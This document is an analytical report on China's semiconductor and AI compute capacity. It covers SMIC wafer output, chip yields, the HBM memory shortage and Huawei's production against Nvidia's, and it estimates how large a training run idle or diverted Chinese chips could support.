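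The older factories are also busy. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, up from 93.7% in the second, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). Its total capacity is equivalent to about 496,000 12-inch wafers a month, 12 inches being the size used for advanced chips. The unused 2.7% was about 13,000 wafers a month, less than the roughly 5% of capacity that SMIC prefers to keep for research, according to TrendForce, a market-research firm.

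SMIC's smaller rival Hua Hong is in a similar position. *China’s SMIC, Hua Hong Post Triple-Digit Profit Gains for Second Quarter* (Zhang, 2026) attributes both companies' profits partly to a tight supply of older processes. Any glut of older chips has therefore mostly gone. Demand for phones and cheap consumer electronics is still weak, so Huang's remark may be true of some products.

The division between old and new factories isn't absolute, because SMIC could in principle move machines from older chips to advanced ones. SMIC has no extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it prints 7 nm chips on older lithography machines by exposing some layers several times. One such machine, ASML's NXT:1980, can make 7 nm chips, and some SMIC sites can still buy it, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Dylan Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). However, moving machines would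 probably lose SMIC several older wafers for each advanced one it gained, because repeated exposures slow each machine down and other steps need different equipment.

### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip goes through several stages, and a shortage at any of them limits the final number:

1. A factory prints many copies of a processor on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across.
2. The factory tests the copies, called dies, and cuts them apart. The share that work is the yield.
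3. A memory maker stacks memory dies on top of one another to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor quickly.
4. A packaging company mounts the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring.
5. The finished chip goes onto a card and into a server.

A 910C contains two processor dies and eight 16-gigabyte HBM stacks. Packaging these parts together can fail, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of 910C packages work.

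Yield falls sharply as dies get larger. If defects are spread randomly, it is:

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processors work. At 137 square millimetres, that implies a D of about 0.0026. The same defect rate gives these results for Ascends:

| Chip | Dies per chip | Area of each die, square millimetres | Dies on a wafer | Yield | Chips per wafer, before packaging |
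|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 1 | 137 | 460 | 70% | 320 |
| Ascend 950 | 2 | 400 | 143 | 35% | 25 |
| Ascend 910C | 2 | 665 | 80 | 18% | 7 |

SMIC doesn't publish its real yields, so the table is only a guide. It does show how much Huawei gained from the 950's smaller dies. A wafer holds less than twice as many 950 dies as 910C dies, but produces more than three times as many working chips.

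### How many advanced wafers China makes

Estimates of China's advanced chip production differ by a factor of more than three. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. A year after that forecast, Huxiu (虎嗅网) put N+2, one of SMIC's 7 nm processes, at about 70,000 wafers a month, but named no source.

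The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported a much lower figure. According to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026), China made fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers, presumably a month, in February 2026 and aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) adds that some of Nikkei's sources spoke of another 500,000 by 2030.

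Nikkei's figure covers the whole country, so it should be higher than SemiAnalysis's estimate for SMIC alone. Nikkei may have counted wafers that factories finished, while SemiAnalysis estimated what the equipment could process. If both are right, more than half of SMIC's advanced capacity was unused or not yet working properly. SMIC's high overall utilisation doesn't rule this out, because by SemiAnalysis's figures, advanced lines make up only about an eighth of its capacity. A company can also leave equipment out of its official capacity until that equipment is ready for production.

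Huawei could have made every Ascend processor it shipped in 2024 and 2025 from TSMC's dies, so those sales don't prove that SMIC can make AI processors in large numbers. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei illegally obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. They put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. Those shipments would have taken about 2.0 to 2.2 million dies, or 2.5 to 2.8 million if a fifth of the packages failed.

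In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a calculation for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire says SMIC may have made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs. Patel and colleagues, by contrast, expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, many of which would have to wait for memory.

The Ascend 950 is a better test because Huawei depends much more on SMIC for it. Huawei reportedly plans to ship 750,000 of the cheaper version, the 950PR, in 2026. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), based on a teardown of a Huawei phone chip, concludes that SMIC's newest process, N+3, works for phone chips but would have yields too low for large AI chips. But Epoch AI thinks Huawei makes the 950, which is already in mass production, with N+3. Both could be partly right, because Huawei can split a processor into smaller dies and accept yields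 that would be too low for a company with foreign competitors.

### Three AI chips per wafer

虎嗅网 estimates that SMIC's 70,000 wafers a month would produce about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026. That is surprisingly few:

2.6 million / (70,000 × 12) ≈ 3.1 chips per wafer

A wafer has room for about 40 pairs of 910C dies or 71 pairs of 950 dies. If SMIC used all its N+2 wafers for AI chips, the implied yield would be only about 8% for the 910C or 4% for the 950. Yields that low are possible for a new process, but SMIC has been making 7 nm chips for years.

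More likely, most of the wafers go to other products, such as phone processors and the central processors in servers. At the yields in the table above, SMIC would need about 12% of the wafers to make 2.6 million 950s, or 44% to make as many 910Cs, leaving 56% to 88% for other products. This is the best numerical support for the idea that China has advanced capacity it could redirect to AI.

Nikkei's estimate implies much less spare capacity. If China makes only 20,000 advanced wafers a month, it would need about 11 chips from each wafer to make 2.6 million. At the same yields, that is more than a wafer of 910Cs can provide and over 40% of what a wafer of 950s can provide.

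虎嗅网 also puts demand for Chinese AI chips at 4.2 million or more, which leaves a shortfall of nearly 40%. If the lines mostly make other products, SMIC could remove this shortfall by giving AI chips about 60% more wafers. Huawei would have to compete for those wafers with Cambricon, Alibaba and a dozen other designers. 虎嗅网 puts Huawei's share of the advanced capacity at about 43% and Cambricon's at about 11%. If those shares apply to the 2.6 million chips, Huawei would get about 1.1 million.

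### Taking capacity from phones

Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei has no strategic reason to make phone processors. Its Chinese rivals Oppo and Xiaomi can still have theirs made at TSMC, so China would not run out of phones if SMIC stopped making Huawei's. They say that Huawei's Ascend AI chips would need at most 20,000 of SMIC's advanced wafers a month. They say this would yield millions of dies "per month", but they probably mean per year, because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million 910C dies before any rejects. They also say that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Ascends.

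The trade-off between phones and AI chips is easy to estimate. At the yields above, one wafer makes 320 phone processors or 25 Ascend 950s, so an Ascend costs about 13 phones. If Huawei made ten million fewer phones, it could have:

10 million / 320 × 25 ≈ 780,000 more Ascend 950s

Packaging losses of 20% would reduce this to about 620,000, which is still around 40% of Huawei's expected production for 2026. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, so it could make this change without leaving the phone business.

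Huawei has reasons not to cut phone production, however. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that SMIC earns reliable money from small dies with good yields. Huawei also uses phones to practise making better AI chips. By 2030 it wants to stack two layers of circuits in its Ascend AI chips, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Epoch AI expects it to refine the technique first on several generations of phone processors, which are small and cool enough for engineers to learn on.

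SMIC has recently moved capacity away from phone chips, but not to AI processors. Phones brought in 14.3% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21.5% a year earlier. Because total revenue grew by a third, phone revenue fell by only about 11%. *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*, a brokerage note by 付 and 王 (2026), says SMIC gave the freed capacity to products such as specialised memory and power-management chips. AI servers need these parts too, and SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that demand for them had grown faster than expected (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Old factories can therefore supply parts for AI data centres, but the processors must be made elsewhere.

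### The memory limit

More processor dies are of little use without memory. A 910C with eight HBM stacks can't ship with six. Patel and colleagues estimate that without a memory shortage, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. They expected ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks that year:

2 million / 8 = 250,000 910Cs

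By this estimate, the processor factories could make 20 times as many chips as the memory factories could supply with memory. Even if SMIC's capacity were less than half of SemiAnalysis's estimate, memory would still be by far the tighter limit.

Huawei got around the shortage in 2024 and 2025 by using foreign memory. The United States announced controls on exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, and Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in the month before the controls took effect. In all, Chinese companies acquired about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

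The Chinese government also seems to regard memory as the main limit on chip production. According to Patel and colleagues, it asked the United States during trade talks in 2025 to relax the controls on HBM, but not the controls on lithography machines or access to TSMC. If its processor factories had been the main limit, it would probably have asked for help with them first.

CXMT has plenty of ordinary memory capacity that it could convert to HBM. SemiAnalysis expected it to process about 300,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and Patel and colleagues say that less than half of such capacity could supply tens of millions of HBM stacks a year. To convert its lines, CXMT would need to add equipment that drills connections through the dies and stacks them, much of which it can still buy from Japan. It would also give up ordinary memory sales during what *China's memory giants have a record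 year* (Downing, 2026) describes as a boom. SMIC faces a similar choice between making phone chips and AI chips.

Huawei's other solution is to use less HBM. The 950PR has slower memory, similar to the kind used in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading models and predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch AI now expects nearly twice as many, half of them 950PRs. This is Epoch AI's breakdown, with approximate H100-equivalents worked out from each chip's rated speed:

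| Chip | Number in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 | Foreign HBM acquired by the end of 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 950PR strengthens the argument for redirecting phone capacity. If Huawei made ten million fewer phones with 12 gigabytes of memory each, it would free about as much memory as 780,000 950PR chips need, as well as the wafers for the phones' processors. The two kinds of memory aren't identical, so the switch would take some work.

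Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of inference, when a model processes its input. Its memory is only as fast as the 910B's, but Huawei has trained large models on chips like the 910B, so the 950PR may still have some use in training. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's plans through 2029 that the company will rely on slower memory again, though a severe shortage could change those plans.

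### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI and McGuire both conclude that Huawei makes only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates how many chips Huawei can complete with the available memory, while McGuire assumes a number of chips and multiplies it by the speeds each company has published.

In McGuire's median scenario, Huawei makes 400,000 AI chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. In his high scenario, it makes twice as many in each of those years. He assumes that half of Huawei's 2026 chips are 910Cs and the rest are 950s, and that Nvidia makes 4.5 million chips in 2025 and increases production by 50% a year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2026 output to be 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, and Huawei's to be equivalent to 880,000 H100s.

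| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median scenario | Under 3% | About 2% | 1% | – |
| McGuire, high scenario | 5% | 4% | 2% | – |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | – | Under 4% | – | – |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | – | About 0.5% | – | About 1% |

McGuire presents the high scenario as very generous to Huawei, but its 800,000 chips for 2025 match the estimates of both Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis. He says SemiAnalysis forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but it forecast 805,000 for that year and about 300,000 for 2026. The high scenario is therefore the more realistic one, and its 2026 figure is close to Epoch AI's.

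McGuire wants to keep export controls, so he has a reason to emphasise Huawei's weakness. His conclusion doesn't depend on that emphasis, because Huawei's production falls further behind even in the high scenario.

Epoch AI's estimate of how many AI chips Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM depends on CXMT expanding quickly. Following SemiAnalysis, Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, plus all the output of XMC, a much smaller maker, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Under these assumptions, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million from Nvidia.

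That estimate can understate Chinese production because it leaves out the 950PR, whose memory is probably also Chinese. Adding it brings chips with Chinese memory to about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or about 2% of Nvidia's output. Huawei also compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth. By that measure, its chips with Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

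More high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help Huawei, but it would not close the gap with Nvidia soon. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers could supply, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, China uses 600,000 wafers a month for HBM and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That would be at most 18% of the output Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, but it would be far more than all the AI computing power now in China and could be enough for a very large training run.

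### The latest news on memory and Huawei's factories

CXMT now makes small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that as few as 20% of the chips were usable. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, puts the yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the Korean market leader. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's yield, it could get nearly three times as much memory from the same wafers.

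CXMT has sent memory samples to several Chinese chip designers and plans limited production by the end of 2026. One person familiar with the tests told Reuters that the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. That would be good enough for the 950DT, which needs HBM3 or better. The bigger problem is volume, since memory that CXMT starts making in December won't add to Huawei's 2026 production.

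In late November, Downing reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, so Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks somewhat high. If Huawei made none of those chips, its total would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's output, still within the forecast of less than 4%.

Downing also reports that Huawei is shipping HBM under its own name without saying who makes it. Huawei may be packaging dies from CXMT or XMC, using up foreign stock, or making memory in factories that outsiders know little about. If Huawei has a large HBM source of its own, Epoch AI's forecast is too low.

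Evidence from the rest of the industry suggests that memory is very short. According to Popa, smuggled HBM can cost several times the normal price. Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% in September as memory became more expensive. Cambricon's sales also fell short of expectations because it could not get enough chips. It buys from the same factories as Huawei, so its shortfall in sales could also reflect a shortage of processor dies.

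Huawei's own processor factories are the other major uncertainty. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei and its affiliates spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made Huawei the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cite reports that these factories could produce more than SMIC in 2026. But Nikkei's February report describes several Huawei-linked companies as still expanding or hoping to start advanced production. If Nikkei's total of fewer than 20,000 wafers was right, it is very unlikely that they were making more than SMIC at that point.

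New processor factories won't change Huawei's output much while HBM is the limit. They could let Huawei make more 950PRs, or leave more of SMIC's capacity to Cambricon and others. They would matter most around 2028, when Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, down from 73 times. By then, Huawei's slower processors would account for almost as much of its gap with Nvidia as its lack of memory.

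### Imports of Nvidia's H200

China could fill its data centers more quickly with imported chips. The 850,000 H200s that the January 2026 US rule would allow have nearly as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in one year than it could make for itself in any year until 2028 or 2029.

Sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China have been tiny. Beijing at first blocked imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. In July it was reportedly about to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" (Feng 2026, *Game-changer?*). Later that month Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Washington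 wasn't the main cause of the delay, at least by then. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* describes Kessler pressing his staff to approve sales faster.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which have to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that most must stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough power for them. Running 100,000 chips would take about 128 megawatts before cooling. Ulanqab could easily supply that, but most of the chips can't go there under these terms.

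Nvidia ended even these sales in November. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, on how national security was changing its market. Huang is back as chief executive and could try to resume sales, but Beijing would still have to let more of the chips into the mainland before they could fill its empty data halls.

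## How large a training run the idle chips could support

With new chips scarce, China could try to assemble a large training run from chips it already has but doesn't use. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into the model. For a pool of idle chips, that is:

operations = idle cards × H100-equivalents per card × usable share × operations a second × model FLOP utilisation × seconds

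The usable share is the fraction of the cards that an operator could join into one training cluster. An H100 performs up to 0.989 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in FP16. Over 90 days, at a model FLOP utilisation of 30%, one H100-equivalent therefore contributes:

0.989 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 7.776 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²¹ operations

### Two estimates, sixteen times apart

A low estimate starts from the 274,000 cards that were idle on average in CAICT's 2025 card-hour figures. Suppose that each is worth 0.4 of an H100, about the same as an Ascend 910B, and that all of them could work together:

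274,000 × 0.4 × 2.3 × 10²¹ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations

If an operator could connect only 10% of the cards, the run would shrink to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, still slightly more than GPT-4's roughly 2.0 × 10²⁵ at the same utilisation.

A high estimate starts from the official national total of 2.5 million H100-equivalents and supposes that 70% of it is idle, because so many people put utilisation at 30%:

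2.5 million × 0.7 × 2.3 × 10²¹ ≈ 4.0 × 10²⁷ operations

The idle rates in the two cases are similar, at 63% and 70%, so the results differ mainly because the rates apply to different stocks of chips. CAICT's 434,000 cards are equivalent to about 174,000 H100s, at 0.4 H100s per card, while the national total is 14 times as large. Applying the 70% rate to CAICT's cards would raise the low estimate only to 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Applying the 63% rate to the national total would give 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

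The high estimate is hard to believe, because nobody has measured such an idle rate for the whole country and the large companies say they are short of chips. A formula from Tencent Cloud's Zhang Jin implies that only half of the capacity is available to another user, which would reduce the estimate to 2.9 × 10²⁷. Some of that half would be inference chips that are free only at night.

The low estimate could be too low, because CAICT's figures seem to cover only about a tenth of China's cards.

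### Which assumptions matter most

In the low case, the number of idle cards comes from survey data and the H100's speed from Nvidia's specifications. The other inputs are assumptions. This table changes one at a time:

| Change to the low case | Operations |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Each card is worth 0.15 of an H100, like Nvidia's H20 | 0.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Each card is worth 0.76 of an H100, like the Ascend 910C | 4.8 × 10²⁶ |
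| Model FLOP utilisation is 15% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Model FLOP utilisation is 35% | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| The run lasts 180 days | 5.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Only 10% of the cards are usable | 0.25 × 10²⁶ |
| The 63% idle rate applies to the whole national stock | 36 × 10²⁶ |

Counting each card as 0.4 of an H100 is somewhat generous. The average card in China is worth about 0.3 of an H100, and some Chinese chips are much slower. By ChinaTalk's count, the 200,000 chips from Baidu's Kunlunxin unit average 0.13.

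The utilisation range comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China. A pool of older, mixed cards would probably reach lower utilisation than the 30% Huawei achieved with its Pangu model.

The usable share is the most uncertain assumption about the cards themselves. The 10% figure is a guess. It equals 27,400 cards, or two or three clusters of the size CAICT recommends for pre-training a large model. Nobody has published a list of idle cards by model, location and network, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

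The training run would be small if several assumptions proved too optimistic at once. If each card were worth 0.3 of an H100, 10% of the cards were usable and utilisation were 15%, the run would total about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That would still be enough to train GLM-5, which took about 6.8 × 10²⁴.

### Comparison with frontier training runs

The largest training run with a published estimate was for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, puts the run at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The previous record was about 5 × 10²⁶, for xAI's Grok 4, according to Epoch AI. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate, so there may have been larger runs.

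Anthropic has apparently made frontier models with much less computation. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the company as saying that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including the stages after pre-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, but not necessarily the largest. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 may have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that Anthropic's next model could take about 1.5 × 10²⁷.

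The next table shows how many H100-equivalents each training run would need over 90 days at 30% utilisation. The pool contains about 110,000 H100-equivalents in the low case and 1.75 million in the high case.

| Run | Operations | H100-equivalents needed | Share of low-case pool | Share of high-case pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 3,000 | 3% | 0.2% |
| Most 2026 Claude models, at most | 1 × 10²⁶ | 43,000 | 40% | 2.5% |
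| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 217,000 | 198% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 407,000 | 372% | 23% |

In the low case, the idle chips can't support a training run as large as GPT-6 Astra's, even if all of them are usable. In the high case, an operator would have to join nearly a quarter of the idle chips into one cluster for a run that size. Whether idle chips could support a frontier run therefore depends first on which estimate of the idle pool is more accurate.

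If a leading model needs only 10²⁶ operations, as the Anthropic figure suggests, 40% of the low-case pool could train one, provided that Chinese developers had methods and data as good as Anthropic's. With worse methods, they would need more operations for the same result. Nesov supposes that techniques new in 2026 may cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third. If Chinese developers learned these techniques, the same idle chips could train more capable models.

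The comparison also depends on the number format used in training. Epoch AI does not adjust its totals for the format, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra mostly in the faster FP8 format, the same run would need only about 200,000 H100s. Idle Chinese chips that can't use FP8 would not get this speedup.

Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the low-case run would be about ten months behind GPT-6 Astra if all the cards are usable, and more than two years behind if only 10% are.

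### The largest single sites

In the United States, a single site can have enough chips for such a run. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. In 90 days at 30% utilisation, it could perform 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, ten times as many as the low-case run needs. New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has more electrical power, with 1,037 megawatts against 946 for Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

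China's largest known sites are far smaller than Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a campus in Inner Mongolia with Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs equal to about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates that another large site, north-west of Beijing, has the equivalent of only 32,000 H100s. The two sites have almost the same power, about 170 megawatts each, but Epoch AI thinks Alibaba's is full of H20s, which are slow at arithmetic. An earlier Epoch AI dataset credited Zhangbei with 130,000 H100-equivalents, so even satellite-based estimates can be revised fourfold.

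Horinger alone could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if all its buildings worked on one model. That is three-quarters of the low-case run and nearly twice the upper limit Anthropic gives for most of its 2026 models. But Horinger's buildings are in separate zones, and Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data centre whether or not a network connects them. Its largest operating building has about 40,000 H100-equivalents, just short of the 43,000 needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

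Tom's Hardware reports that the developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is starting up a bigger site, a 1-gigawatt data centre built entirely on Chinese chips. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, the site would hold about 480,000 H100-equivalents when full, enough for a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. Tom's Hardware doubts that Chinese factories can make enough chips to fill it quickly.

### What else a laboratory needs computing power for

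One affordable run would not give China a frontier laboratory. Before the final run, developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared spending on the final runs with each company's total spending on computing for research and development:

| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
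|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

If one laboratory had the whole low-case pool for a year, it could perform about 1.0 × 10²⁷ operations at 30% utilisation, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra took. But if final training runs took 10% to 23% of those operations, only 1.0 to 2.4 × 10²⁶ would go into all the laboratory's released models together. Final runs would probably take a larger share, because Denain and Wu measured shares of spending, and experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do.

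A Chinese laboratory might need fewer experiments than OpenAI because it can learn from published papers, rumours and the answers of leading models. Denain and Wu tested this and found mixed evidence. MiniMax spent a larger share on final training runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show a pattern.

Reinforcement learning takes more chip time per operation than pre-training, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory while generating attempts. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. At 10%, the low-case pool would perform about 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a third of the pre-training figure. However, reinforcement learning is easier to spread over many sites.

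A finished model also needs chips to serve its users. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and split them roughly evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The research and development half was about eight times the low-case pool. Even the high-case pool would just match what OpenAI had a year ago.

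After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026 so that it could keep serving existing ones, Tom's Hardware reports. A state laboratory that trained a successful model would soon face the same choice. Growing demand could also absorb the idle chips before anyone pooled them. In ChinaTalk's model, if Chinese inference grew fivefold during 2026, in line with worldwide growth in AI use, it would need 1.2 million H100-equivalents running at all times, nearly half of the official total.

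### A state order to pool idle chips

Beijing has so far tried to sell idle capacity through shared platforms. It could instead order owners to hand over their chips, or access to them, for a national training run.

The government already has power over many owners of the idle chips. Local governments and state telecoms operators own many of the least-used clusters. Everlyn and colleagues find that the telecoms operators own a third of the country's data-centre capacity, and a minister could instruct the heads of these companies directly. Local governments would obey too, but many would want someone to take over their centres' debts.

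Private owners would be harder to deal with, because the government would first have to find the cards that speculators bought, then pay for them or seize them. Some smuggled chips may also be idle, and their owners have good reason not to disclose them. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not repair a large cluster of smuggled chips.

If the government took only the idle cards, it would displace little work at first. Some of those cards are spare capacity for busy hours and breakdowns, though, so customers might notice slower service. Taking all 434,000 surveyed cards would add another 160,000 to the idle ones and raise the low-case run from 2.5 to 4.0 × 10²⁶ operations. That run would still be less than half the size of GPT-6 Astra's, and every customer of those centres would lose service.

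A run on the scale of the high case would need chips from the large companies as well. ChinaTalk's breakdown of Chinese inference in early 2026 gives some idea of what would stop:

- Services for businesses used about 50,000 H100-equivalents.
- Surveillance, military, industrial and other miscellaneous systems used about 45,000.
- Recommendation systems for apps such as Douyin and Taobao used about 30,000.
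- Some 300 million casual chatbot users together needed only about 1,000.

These numbers are rough, and ChinaTalk is least sure of the figure for surveillance and military systems. The government would probably exempt those systems, and stopping the recommendation systems would hurt some of China's largest companies. Banning casual chatbot use would free almost no computing capacity and would annoy hundreds of millions of people.

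Time is a bigger problem for the plan. To put the low-case cards in one place, the government would need about 230 megawatts at Horinger's ratio, more than Horinger now has. Epoch AI allows three months to fit out a finished Horinger building with servers. Officials would also have to list the cards, settle with their owners and move the hardware, and engineers would have to connect and test the cluster. Six months to a year seems a realistic minimum if a suitable hall is ready. If not, it could take longer, as Huawei's earlier buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of shell construction to full operation.

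Existing halls could house some of the idle cards. Epoch AI uses a reported rack occupancy of about 76% for the Horinger area. If Huawei's buildings have the same occupancy, they have room for roughly another 26,000 H100-equivalents, or 64,000 low-case cards. Many of the idle cards are Ascends, so Huawei's engineers would at least know the hardware.

The largest training runs would have grown by the time a pooled run began. If they keep growing fivefold a year, the record will be about 4.7 × 10²⁷ operations by September 2027. Even the high-case pooled run would be slightly smaller than that, and the low-case run would be about a twentieth of the size.

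### Diverting busy chips instead

If the government urgently wanted one very large run, it would do better to take over busy clusters than to use idle chips. Busy clusters already have fast networks and staff who know how to run them. The government could order existing work cleared from such a cluster in days or weeks, although adapting a new developer's software might take much longer.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers use the equivalent of 128,000 H100s for training. These chips include many of the country's best, and in 90 days at 30% utilisation they could perform 3.0 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly more than the idle chips could in the low case. But they are divided among about 20 developers, so combining them would raise some of the same problems of distance and mixed hardware as combining the idle chips. Using them all for one run would also stop almost all other large-scale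 training in China for three months.

To match GPT-6 Astra in 90 days, the government would need the whole training pool and another 279,000 H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of the chips ChinaTalk estimates China has installed for inference. A 180-day run would need the training pool and another 76,000. But Chinese developers would lose half a year of their own work, and the country would be relying on one model instead of many.

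China may already have single clusters that could perform more computation than the usable idle chips. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true and each chip is equivalent to 0.4 of an H100, the cluster could perform 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, almost twice as many as the low-case pool could perform with 10% of its cards.

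The government could also combine the two approaches by clearing Horinger for a training run and moving the displaced inference to idle cards elsewhere. Replacing all of Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents would take about 200,000 idle cards at 0.4 H100-equivalents each, which is within the low-case pool. The idle cards could stay where they are, but engineers would have to prepare each centre to run the displaced models. Many of the idle cards are Ascends like Horinger's, which would reduce the work.
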